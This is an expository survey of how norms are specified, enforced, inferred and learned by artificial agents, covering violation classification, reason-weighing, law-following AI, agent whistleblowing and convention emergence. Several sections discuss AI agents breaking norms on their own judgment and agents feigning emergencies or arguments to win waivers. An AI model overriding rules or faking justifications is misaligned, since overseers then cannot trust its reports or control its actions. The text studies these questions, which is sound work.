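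The activists' actions fit the standard definition of civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes this definition from John Rawls. The classification by Slavkovik and colleagues is narrower, because the agent must call for reform of the rule it breaks. Anti-war protesters who occupy a government building usually don't object to trespass law. Most scholars still count this as civil disobedience, since people can't directly disobey every policy they oppose, but the narrower classification would make it a direct violation.

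The example of trolling is a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants the world to know that the fines don't matter to someone so rich. Slavkovik and colleagues describe trolls as wanting the sanction, but this owner just doesn't care about it. Unless the owner wants to be fined, the car is a direct violator under their definition, not a troll. Playful protest is also hard to classify. Some theorists regard website attacks by the hacker collective Anonymous as civil disobedience, although the attackers acted partly for amusement. Under the classification, attackers who state a cause aren't trolls, but they are civil disobedients only if they accept the sanction.

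### From the observed act to the response

The institution handles each case in three tiers by monitoring, classifying and responding. It opens a case for every event it observes and assigns each violation to exactly one type. The case file records who did what and when, the circumstances, the evidence, the agent's account and any argument the agent offers.

The monitoring tier works out which norms applied and which the act broke. If it broke none, the institution closes the case. If it broke a norm and the file has gaps or inconsistencies, the institution tries to resolve them and then checks the norms again.

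It next decides whether to waive the sanction. It can do so only if the agent has offered a justification, the enforcement policy permits a waiver for that kind of breach, and the justification passes validation. To pass, the justification must at least be relevant, agree with the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. If a taxi's passenger really was ill, hospital records might be enough to validate the taxi's justification, and its case would then have the status "breached, waived".

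The classifying tier sorts the remaining violations by asking these questions in order:

1. Has the agent offered an excuse that passes validation? If so, the violation was unintentional.
2. Has it declared the act publicly, offered a valid explanation, called for reform of the rule and shown that it will accept the sanction? If so, this is civil disobedience.
3. Has it declared the act publicly, offered no argument, behaved provocatively (for example, by boasting) and sought the sanction? If so, this is trolling.
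4. If none of these applies, the act was a direct violation.

In this tier, only the agent's own declaration makes a violation public, so a taxi caught speeding on camera doesn't count as a protester. The last step also makes direct violation the default, which is sometimes harsh. Suppose a passenger faked an emergency and the taxi believed it. Hospital records would contradict the taxi's justification, and unless the taxi offered its mistake as an excuse, the institution would class it with taxis that speed to save time.

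Singh and Singh, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, assess a violation on three grounds. For the taxi, the objective question is whether there was an emergency, the subjective question is whether the taxi believed there was one, and the practical question is whether speeding was wise in the circumstances. The deceived taxi fails only on the objective ground.

In the final tier, the institution sanctions direct violators and audits its monitoring. It usually responds more mildly to unintentional violations and tries to make the norm clearer. For a justified exception, it records the breach and waives or reduces the sanction. It normally sanctions civil disobedients, but passes a record of their protest to whoever reviews the norms. It sanctions trolls and excludes them from that review, though their behaviour may lead it to reconsider the size of the sanctions.

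### Why norms and enforcement policy are separate

Slavkovik and colleagues separate the norms, which determine what counts as a violation, from the enforcement policy, which sets the sanctions and determines which arguments the institution accepts. Waiving a fine therefore neither changes the speed limit nor hides that a taxi exceeded it.

Suppose taxis exceed the speed limit 1,000 times in a month, and emergencies justify 300 of those cases. If the limit exempted emergencies, the records would show 700 violations, and the other 300 cases would count as compliance. If norms and policy are separate, the records show 700 violations without a waiver and 300 with one, so an auditor could notice if one company claimed far more emergencies than its competitors. The institution can also raise the fine for the rich speeder without changing the speed limit.

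Only civil disobedience leads to a review of the norm, because the activists identify a rule, explain the harm it does and accept a ban to make their point. A taxi's speeding to save time is not an objection to the speed limit. An emergency is a reason to make a single exception to the limit, and a troll gives reviewers no argument to assess.

This restriction keeps irrelevant cases out of the review, but it can also exclude useful ones. If emergencies caused most of the speeding on the road to a hospital, the limit there might need to change even if nobody protested. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that reasons for disobedience can reveal problems with how an institution manages its norms, but their procedure doesn't send waived cases for review.

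### Weighing reasons in pairs

An agent that can foresee these responses can consider them before it acts. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a method from the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which the agent compares its options two at a time and gives each reason two weights. The justifying weight measures how strongly the reason supports choosing one option over the other, and the requiring weight measures how strongly it counts against choosing the other.

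A rescue case shows why a reason might need more than one weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, a bystander can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. The entry assigns illustrative weights of 100 to saving the child and 500 to avoiding the burns. If each reason has a single weight and the heavier one wins, it would be wrong for the bystander to save the child.

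Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, contrasts this single scale with one that separates justifying weight from requiring weight. An article from William & Mary, Tucker's university, quotes Tucker as saying that self-interested reasons seem only to justify. They make staying safe permissible without making the rescue a mistake. Suppose avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, while saving the child has a weight of 100 for both. The bystander may stay outside, because the justifying weight for avoiding the burns (500) is at least the requiring weight for saving the child (100). The bystander may also go in, because the justifying weight for saving the child (100) is at least the requiring weight for avoiding the burns (0).

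In general, an option is acceptable against a rival if its justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's requiring weight. An option is decisive against a rival, and the agent must prefer it, if its requiring weight exceeds the rival's justifying weight. If several options are acceptable against all their rivals, the agent ranks them by a third, "commending" weight.

An activist on the social media platform can obey by not posting, post covertly, or post openly as a protest. The first comparison is between open protest and obedience:

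| Reason | Supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stance | Protest | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a ban | Obedience | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | Obedience | 2 | 1 |

Protest is acceptable because its total justifying weight of 8 exceeds the requiring weight of 3 for obedience. It is also decisive because its requiring weight of 5 exceeds the justifying weight of 4 for obedience.

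The activist then compares protest with covert posting. Protest creates more pressure for reform (justifying weight 4, requiring weight 3) and is more transparent (2 and 1). Covert posting has a lower risk of detection (2 and 2) and a lighter expected sanction (1 and 2). Protest is acceptable because its total justifying weight of 6 exceeds covert posting's total requiring weight of 4. It is also decisive because its total requiring weight of 4 exceeds covert posting's total justifying weight of 3, so the activist posts openly.

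Slavkovik and colleagues chose these weights to illustrate the method, and small changes would alter the result. If avoiding a ban had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, obedience would total 5 and become acceptable too. The weights for covert posting may also count one advantage twice, since a lower risk of detection also lowers the expected sanction.

The example doesn't need two kinds of weight either, because the justifying weights alone favour protest by 8 to 4 and 6 to 3. Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that the distinction between the two kinds is "not in good standing", partly because attempts to motivate it with parallel definitions fail. If Berker is right, the activist's choice could still be justified, but the bystander's freedom to choose would need a different explanation.

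### Whether agents ought to disobey

The activist's calculation depends on the activist's own priorities. A stronger claim is that agents sometimes have a duty to break a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues trace this claim to Singh and Singh and to Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, who want agents to reason about the values that norms serve. The argument has four premises:

1. Norms exist to serve values, as speed limits serve road safety.
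2. Since designers can't foresee every case, obeying a norm will sometimes damage the value it serves.
3. In such a situation, the agent has more reason to protect the value than to obey the norm.
4. Agents can recognise at least some of these situations when they arise.

If all four are true, agents ought to break norms in the situations they recognise, and designers ought to make them able to.

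The third premise is the most contentious. Singh and Singh support the duty with legal theory and court decisions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and killed her two months later. The therapist had warned campus police but not Tarasoff or her parents. California's Supreme Court allowed the parents' claim that this was negligent, which meant that therapists could be required, not just permitted, to break the usual norm of patient confidentiality.

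Singh and Singh limit the duty to harms that the agent could foresee and that follow closely from obeying, a limit they take from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. In that case, railway workers helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion brought down a scale, which injured Mrs Palsgraf on the platform. The court found the railway not negligent because its workers could not have foreseen her injury. The limit makes the fourth premise easier to accept, since agents need to recognise only the clearer cases.

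These decisions show how courts judge people, and Singh and Singh acknowledge that comparable cases about self-driving cars had not yet arisen. Their evidence comes from the United States, Canada and Britain, and they accept that other cultures may give less weight to personal interests. The evidence also omits many ordinary emergencies in which the police waive the penalty and the case never reaches court.

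The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* presents an opposing approach, in which AI systems refuse to break any applicable law. Supporters of this approach argue that legal prohibitions are usually clearer than moral ones, and that the law has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. They consider refusal particularly important for agents under government control, because it prevents unlawful acts instead of leaving courts to remedy them afterwards.

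One reply is that the law already contains exceptions. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), which Singh and Singh also discuss, a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock to protect his family from a storm. The Vermont Supreme Court held that this was not trespass because necessity justified it. A law-following agent could therefore have done the same. The two approaches conflict only where the law provides no exception. In those cases, the advantage of clear rules has to be weighed against the harm of obeying a bad rule.

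### Feigned reasons and mistaken institutions

An agent that knows how the institution classifies violations can invent an argument that fits the category it wants. It gains most by faking an emergency, because a waiver can cancel the sanction. Validation gives some protection, but motives are harder to check than medical records. A troll that adds a plausible complaint about the rule no longer meets the definition of a troll, and if it also claims to accept the sanction, its complaint may reach the people who review the norms.

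Accepting punishment is evidence of a person's sincerity because the person loses something by it. This may not hold for artificial agents. An agent that loses nothing from a ban gives no evidence of sincerity by accepting it. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), it is unclear whether sanctions would deter AI agents from breaking the law, since their motivations may differ greatly from those of people or companies.

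*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI systems can express commitment to norms without norms governing their behaviour. If so, an agent's stated reasons may reveal little about why it acted. The institution can still judge whether a passenger was ill, or whether a rule harms public health, without knowing whether the agent cared. But this doesn't help it decide whether a violation was intentional, which the classification presupposes. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* against mistaking a mere failure to conform for true disobedience.

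The institution can also make mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it is infallible, and they leave a procedure for contesting its decisions to future work. The institution can reclassify a case when new evidence appears, if it records the change, but the agent can't demand a review. The lack of a way to contest decisions is especially serious in civil disobedience, where the institution judges a protest against its own rules.

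Nobody has tested the design empirically. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that building a toy system in a narrow domain would have revealed no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. Their argument is plausible for the definitions but less so for validation, because only a trial could measure how many false emergencies the institution accepts and how many real ones it rejects.

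### Whistleblowing

Slavkovik and colleagues left whistleblowing out of their classification because it specifically concerns privacy. A whistleblower breaks a duty of confidentiality to expose wrongdoing, may remain anonymous, and usually wants an investigation rather than an end to confidentiality. *Charting Dissent* therefore treats whistleblowing as a form of dissent distinct from civil disobedience. Some philosophers nonetheless count Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance as civil disobedience because he later took responsibility for them and defended them publicly.

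Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose a separate procedure for agents that report on the organisation that made or deployed them. The agent reports to an internal compliance office and may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. To guard against false reports, the institution checks that the agent had privileged access to the information, that it alleges serious wrongdoing, and that the allegation is coherent and consistent with reliable evidence. The institution then replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym and stores the link between the two in a vault that only designated investigators can open.

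Under this procedure, the agent still depends on others to pursue its complaint. If the compliance office ignores a non-urgent report, the institution may pass it to the auditor. But if the agent contacts the auditor itself, the formal rules class this as an unauthorised disclosure and allow the institution to sanction the agent.

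## How an agent works out which norms are in force

The agents described so far received their norms from a rule file or an institution and only had to decide whether to obey them. A newcomer to an existing society may not be given the norms. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) point out in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* that the norms may be unwritten, that there may be too little bandwidth to send them all, and that the newcomer may not share the vocabulary others use to express them. In these cases, it has to infer the norms from what the others do.

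Suppose a delivery robot joins a fleet and notices that no other robot uses the ramp at the east end of the building. A norm may forbid it, or the others may be keeping to routes they learned while the ramp was closed. They may all prefer the lift, or the ramp may be too steep for a loaded robot. The new robot would see the same unused ramp whether the cause was a norm, a habit, a shared preference or a physical constraint.

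### Four kinds of evidence

Regular conduct is the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. It is enough for an agent that only copies the majority, but it doesn't show which of the four explanations is correct. An agent that relies on it can also miss a norm. In one simulated restaurant, only 25 of the 46 customers tipped, yet the waiters sometimes punished those who didn't. An observer who only counted tips might have concluded that tipping was a personal preference.

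Avoiding an act is stronger evidence of a prohibition when the act would have been useful. In Oren and Meneguzzi's method, the observer infers another agent's goal from its actions, then uses a library of known plans to list the other ways of reaching that goal. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, the observer lists "do not travel via London" as a possible prohibition. It deletes the entry as soon as it sees anyone change there. For obligations, the observer starts with every possible obligation and deletes any that a traveller did not fulfil.

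An observer can infer a norm from agents' behaviour only if it knows what they would have done without the norm. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone knows the possible plans and the natural rewards of the environment. For example, an observer who knows that a road is full of potholes won't mistake drivers' avoidance of it for obedience to a norm. In the basic version of their method, a single violation makes the observer discard a genuine prohibition, so they also describe an extension for societies in which agents sometimes break norms.

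A sanction shows that somebody objected to something, and a habit or a steep ramp would not explain that objection. The observer still has to work out what prompted it. This may be any of several recent acts or, if the norm is an obligation, a failure to act. The signal can also be ambiguous. Drivers, for example, honk both to scold and to warn. Where everyone complies, there are no sanctions to learn from. The research questions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) include how to detect prohibitions without enforcement and how to tell one agent's personal norms from those of its society.

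An explicit statement gives the content of the norm directly and can cover situations the newcomer may never witness. However, the speaker may be lying or mistaken, and a notice may stay up after people stop following it, as with a posted speed limit that drivers no longer obey.

### The fruit tree

Bayes' rule combines such evidence into a degree of belief. Suppose a newcomer to a park wonders whether a norm forbids picking fruit from a tree beside the path, and starts with an invented probability of 0.1 that it does. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that half of all passers-by would leave the fruit alone without the norm and 95 per cent would with it.

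The odds of the norm are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they start at 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Each observation multiplies the odds by the probability of that observation if the norm exists, divided by its probability if the norm doesn't exist. This factor is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for abstaining and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for picking.

| What the newcomer has seen | Odds of the norm | Probability of the norm |
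|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| One abstention | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Three abstentions | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Five abstentions | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| Five abstentions, then one unpunished picking | 0.28 | 0.22 |

One picking outweighs several abstentions because it would be rare under the norm, whereas abstentions are common either way. The last row assumes that nobody else was near enough to object, so the lack of punishment is not evidence. Suppose instead that a bystander scolded the picker. If bystanders scold 30 per cent of pickers where the norm exists and 1 per cent where it doesn't, the scolding multiplies the odds by 30. The probability rises from 0.73 before the picking to 0.89 after the scolding, even though the newcomer has just watched someone break the norm.

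The result depends heavily on how tempting the fruit is. If 94 per cent of passers-by would ignore it even without a norm, five abstentions raise the probability of a norm only from 0.100 to 0.105. The result also depends on which explanations the newcomer considers. Suppose it also gives a probability of 0.1 to the fruit being sour, which would make 95 per cent of people abstain, just as the norm would. After five abstentions, the norm and the sour fruit each have a probability of 0.43, and they would remain equally probable however many more people abstained.

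The newcomer could find out by picking some fruit in front of the others. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) formally distinguishes societies in which a new agent will eventually recognise the norms in force however it behaves from those in which it must choose its actions well to do so. Such experiments are risky because the surest way to learn whether an act brings a sanction is to commit it.

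### Noticing that a norm has lapsed

The same calculation can show that a norm has ended, but in its plain form it reacts slowly because it treats the norm as permanent and gives old evidence as much weight as new. After 50 abstentions, the odds in favour of the norm are nearly ten trillion to one. If the norm then lapsed and people went back to picking half the time, the newcomer would need to watch about 36 more passers-by before its belief in the norm fell to one half.

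One remedy is for the newcomer to allow for change, for example by assuming a 1 per cent chance before each observation that the norm has lapsed. Its belief that the norm is in force then levels off just below 0.99, however many abstentions it sees, and two pickings in a row lower that belief to about 0.30. The drawback is that two rule-breakers in succession can convince the newcomer that a norm still in force has lapsed.

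An earlier method, the Obligation Norm Inference algorithm from around 2010, uses a simpler remedy. The agent keeps only a limited history of events and forgets the rest. Its test case was a simulated restaurant. The agent starts with visits that ended in a sanction and looks for what usually came just before it, such as paying and then leaving. It then searches the visits without a sanction for longer sequences that contain the same steps. If these usually run "pay, tip, leave", the missing step is the tip. Several candidate norms may fit the record equally well, so the agent then asks a neighbour whether tipping is a norm.

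Tipping was the agent's sole candidate in 5 per cent of attempts when it examined only the last event before each sanction, and in 85 per cent when it examined the last five. In another run, the waiters stopped punishing at step 300 and started again at step 600. Every agent had dropped the norm by step 500 and recovered it by step 850. The agents dropped it because the sanctions had stopped, regardless of what the customers were doing, so the method would also discard a norm that people kept following without needing to be punished.

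The European research project EMIL focused more on what agents believe. In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009) gave simulated agents a module for recognising norms, then suddenly put up a barrier that stopped them moving between social settings. According to the paper, such agents can form new normative beliefs, and hence new norms, "irrespective of the most frequent actions". *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Andrighetto and Cecconi, 2013) describes the project's full architecture, EMIL-A, whose agents recognise, adopt and comply with norms. In both cases the designers built in the ability to distinguish a norm from a common action, so the simulations explore the effects of that ability but not how an agent could acquire it.

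### Inferring rules from behaviour alone

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason much like the newcomer in the park but consider 68 possible norms at once. In a Markov game, several agents act step by step in an environment that their actions change. Here the agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Each agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The candidate norms are if-then rules, such as "if a cell holds an apple and is not your property, don't move there" or "if the river is more than 30 per cent dirty and you look like a cleaner, clean it".

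The learner gives each candidate rule a starting probability of 0.05. For each rule, it calculates how an agent that knew the rule and wanted to obey it would plan its moves, then compares the result with what the other agents do. Because the plans include the reward for eating apples, passing up an easy apple counts as evidence of a rule. Once a rule's probability reaches 0.95, the learner obeys it. It complies without any sanctions, because its designers made breaking any norm it believes in count against a plan.

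In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn from reward alone had needed millions. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of its accepted rules were real. An agent with those scores would hold about 13 rules, four of them real.

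Oldenburg and Tan traced the errors to two main causes. Some candidate norms overlapped, since anyone who cleans the river at 30 per cent dirt also appears to obey a rule about 40 per cent. Others described situations that never arose. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55 per cent dirty, so the learner never saw agents moving about when it was dirtier, and concluded that a norm forbade it. The learner also underestimated a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase a cleaner in order to pay, and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist, so its confidence in the norm reached only about 0.4.

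The next experiment replaced agents after a fixed lifespan, so each newcomer had to learn from those still alive. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, and only two of the six agents had that role, which left a newcomer with one example to watch. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a long task such as cleaning before finishing it. Agents watching them saw less compliance and became less confident that the norm was in force.

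In a third experiment, three learners started with no norms to copy, and they still came to agree on some. This can start by accident. Suppose one agent happens to try out the rule "if you are facing east, don't move". The others see it standing still, which is slightly more probable if the rule exists, so they raise their estimates that it does and follow it more often themselves. Each then sees more compliance from the rest. That rule did emerge, apparently in six of the 13 runs, although it benefits nobody. The agents update their estimates without considering whether a rule is useful, and the built-in penalty for violations keeps them from abandoning it. Oldenburg and Tan expect norms to be more beneficial when agents choose more strategically which ones to follow.

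The experiment therefore shows that agents can reach agreement on a norm by watching one another, without punishment. It doesn't show why they would care about the norm, because the designers decided that in advance. The agents also assumed that everyone else already knew the norms for certain. That assumption speeds up learning but leads three equally ignorant agents to treat one another's guesses as knowledge.

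### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents see a shared record of every sanction in the society but get no list of candidate rules. An agent sanctions another by hitting it with a beam, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A target that is hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points. If an agent has a target in range and doesn't fire, this is recorded as approval.

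Each agent trains a neural network on these records to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus for firing when the network predicts disapproval and a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for firing when it doesn't. The designers built in the motive to punish as the group does, but did not specify which behavior the group would punish.

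In one game, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. All of them gain if everyone plants the same colour, but they disagree about which one, and each would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, groups with the network concentrated more on a single colour than groups without it, and earned more even after subtracting what they lost through punishments. Both kinds of group punished about equally often, so the gain came from a change in whom the groups with the network punished.

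Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the networks learn that pattern and the bonuses reinforce it. An agent that learns what the group punishes can't tell whether the group is punishing the right thing. The same weakness produced the rule about facing east.

The networks also had trouble retaining norms that worked. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the networks from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the learning continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest this may be because, once agents stop committing an offence, the network gets no new examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves. Freezing the network prevents this, but also stops it from learning that a norm has lapsed. In the same game,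 agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than agents with no network, but not as well as those with the public record.

### Norms stored as sentences

A language-model agent can write down the norms it infers. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, gave each agent a database that stores five things for each norm: the norm in plain English, a score for its importance, a label for whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do, and two switches that show whether it is active and whether it is valid.

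The agent looks for norms in its conversations and in its notes on what it has observed. It stores each candidate norm in a database as inactive. The language model then checks that the candidate matches the conversation or note it came from, that it isn't a duplicate, that its label is right and that it doesn't conflict with a norm the agent already holds. If the candidate passes all four checks, the agent activates it and considers it when planning and acting. When the importance scores of its active norms total more than a set limit, the agent merges related norms into more general ones.

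The last check makes the database slow to reflect changes in a society's norms. An agent that has accepted "tip after meals" would reject "don't tip here" as a conflict, however many people had stopped tipping. The newcomer in the park can revise its belief because it holds a probability, but the database only marks each norm as on or off, so it has no equivalent way to revise.

Ren and colleagues tested the design with ten agents in a simulated café over two simulated days, and repeated the test five times. In every run, all ten agents accepted and followed "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public". Tipping took longer but also became established each time. The researchers had written the first two norms into the descriptions of three agents whose role was to promote them, and two of those three also favoured tipping. The runs show that agents can pick up a norm from others and pass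 it on, but provide little evidence about where norms come from. One norm that the researchers had not written in, "maintain a healthy environment", also appeared, but the underlying models had learned from human writing, in which such advice is common.

One agent, a habitual smoker called Carlos, apologised and put out his cigarette when another agent complained, but lit a new one twelve minutes later. He stored the norm only after a second agent told him that the café prohibited smoking. The next day he followed it and corrected someone else. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) warns that language-model agents may apologise and promise to change without changing their behaviour, and therefore recommends measuring norms in what agents do. Ren and colleagues recorded whether agents complied with norms in their plans and actions, as well as whether they accepted them.

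Thirty people also rated samples of the agents' reasoning on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an overall average of 5.63. Identifying norms from observed behaviour scored 5.13, the lowest of any step, compared with 5.77 for identifying them from conversation.

### Language models as detectors of violations

An agent that knows a norm still has to recognise when it is broken. In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with 80 computer-generated stories about a family at home and ten household norms, such as keeping children out of crawl spaces. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges 86 per cent of the time. It missed 51 per cent of the violations the judges found and raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the other cases. These figures imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations,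 so a detector that never reported one would have scored nearly 80 per cent. All three models in the test did better with prohibitions than with obligations, possibly because a missing act is harder to notice than a forbidden one.

Later models score higher on stories about familiar norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking on doors, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat to an elderly person, and on a four-panel comic strip of each story. The models had to name the norm, say whom it applied to and answer six yes-or-no questions about the events. They averaged 95 per cent on the text and 84 per cent on the comics. GPT-4o scored highest, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results probably understate what current models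 can do.

The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. In these stories, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who let the offence pass. Median accuracy on them was 75 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for ordinary violations. A high average score is easier to reach than it looks, because the correct answer to most of the yes-or-no questions is "no". A model that always answered "no" would get 25 of every 36 questions right, or 69 per cent, but only half of those about metanorms.

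Hundred-word stories about well-known manners are also simpler than the record of a working agent. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to judge agents that were marketing products, running chatbots or managing a fishery in simulation. Its verdicts on individual agents matched those of a more expensive model in 81 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the environment. Where they differed, the cheaper judge tended to miss violations. The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how often either would agree with people. Missed violations go unpunished, and to a newcomer who is watching, that is evidence that there is no norm.

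## How one behaviour becomes dominant through reward and imitation

A fleet of robots can settle on one side of a corridor even if none of them can recognise a norm. A robot may come to keep left because keeping left has brought it more reward, or because it copies others that keep left. A robot that learns from reward needs data only on its own rewards, whereas a robot that copies must observe what others do and, under some copying rules, how much reward they receive.

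### Learning from reward

A simple learner keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each action earns. After every meeting, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the payoff from that meeting and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the new estimate is the latest payoff, while if α is close to 0, a single meeting hardly changes the estimate.

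Suppose robots A, B and C use this rule with α = 0.5. A clean pass earns 1 and a jam earns 0, as in the earlier table. Each robot starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each side, chooses the side with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin if the two are equal.

| Meeting | Choices | Result | A's estimates (left, right) | B's estimates | C's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
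| 1 | A left, B right | Jam | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | B left, C left | Pass | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| 3 | A right, C left | Jam | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| 4 | A left, B left | Pass | 0.63, 0.25 | 0.88, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| 5 | B left, C right | Jam | 0.63, 0.25 | 0.44, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.25 |

After the first jam, A and B each lower their estimate for the side they chose, so A now favours right and B favours left. C first favours left, switches to right after jamming with A, and switches back to left after jamming with B. By the end of the fifth meeting, all three favour left. Every later meeting will be a clean pass, and their estimates for left will climb towards 1. If every coin had landed the other way, the same updates would have led all three to favour right.

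In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau asked whether a whole population of such learners would converge on one norm when several combinations of actions bring equal rewards. They called the process social learning because each agent learns from meetings with many partners instead of adapting to one. Biologists usually use the term for copying, which these agents don't do.

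A year later, in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 simulated drivers on a grid. Two drivers who chose the same side of the road earned 4 each, and two who chose different sides lost 1 each. Driving on the left became the norm in roughly as many runs as driving on the right. Neither side offered a higher payoff, so chance events early in a run decided which one became the norm.

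Mukherjee and colleagues counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. This standard was demanding because their Q-learners tried a random action a tenth of the time. Even if they all favoured the same side, each would take the wrong one in about 5 per cent of meetings, for an average payoff of about 3.53. Groups of Q-learners met the standard after about 100 iterations. It took about 50,000 iterations for groups using fictitious play, in which an agent tracks how often its partners have chosen each side and plays the best reply.

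### A guarantee of convergence

These simulations show that conventions can form, but don't prove that they must. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) proves that they will if agents use a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent using this rule keeps its current action until the other action has earned a higher total reward within the agent's memory.

Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted a rule that designers could install before they knew what the agents would have to agree on. In their example, a factory's robots have been running for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two attachments, and all will go well if they all use the same one. Both attachments are newer than the robots, so the designer could not have specified which one to use, but could have written a rule based on which option has brought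 more reward. The rule therefore uses only the agent's own history and ignores the names of actions and the identities of other agents.

For the coordination game, in which an agent gains 1 for matching and loses 1 for failing to match, they proved that a group with long enough memories will almost certainly reach a convention if it runs for long enough, and will then never leave it. They also proved that any rule of this kind needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* meetings to bring *n* agents to a convention. Only two agents meet at a time, and the pairing is random, so the last few agents with the wrong action may wait a long time for a meeting that could change it.

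The same theorem covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Under the rule, cooperation eventually becomes the convention and stays in place, even though a lone defector would gain. Two agents that defect against each other both lose, which pushes them to try cooperating. Once all the agents cooperate, each one's total reward stays positive, so none tries defecting and discovers that it would earn a higher reward. In practice the process was so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged it useless for most applications.

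Coordination came much faster. In simulations with 100 agents and 800 meetings, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials when they remembered everything. The number rose to 3,298 when each agent wiped its memory after changing its action. Forgetting helped because old experience dates from a time when the group was still divided. But an agent with too short a memory has too small a sample to judge which action is more common. Results were best when agents remembered a period whose length in meetings was two to three times the number of agents in the group.

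Adding more possible conventions slowed agreement less than one might expect. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to more than quadruple the number of conventions to halve the number of successful trials.

### Copying the successful and copying the majority

In the two-action coordination game, an agent that repeats the action with the higher total reward makes the same choice as one that copies the majority of its partners. Suppose two robots pass if they keep to the same side and jam if they don't, and each gains 1 for a pass and loses 1 for a jam. One robot has kept left six times, with four passes and two jams, for a total of 2, and right four times, with one pass and three jams, for a total of −2. Seven of its partners therefore kept left (4 + 3) and three kept right (2 + 1). Left leads by four in both total reward and number of partners, so the robot would keep left under either rule. Shoham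 and Tennenholtz proved that the two rules always agree in this game.

The rules can differ when the options are not equally good. An agent that copies the successful compares its own average payoff with that of another agent, chosen at random. A common formula for the probability that it copies the other's action is the logistic rule:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(other's payoff − own payoff)))

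The number *s* sets how much the difference in payoffs matters. If *s* is 0, the agent has a 50% chance of copying the other agent, whatever their payoffs. If *s* is very large, it almost always copies an agent that earns more than it does and almost never copies one that earns less.

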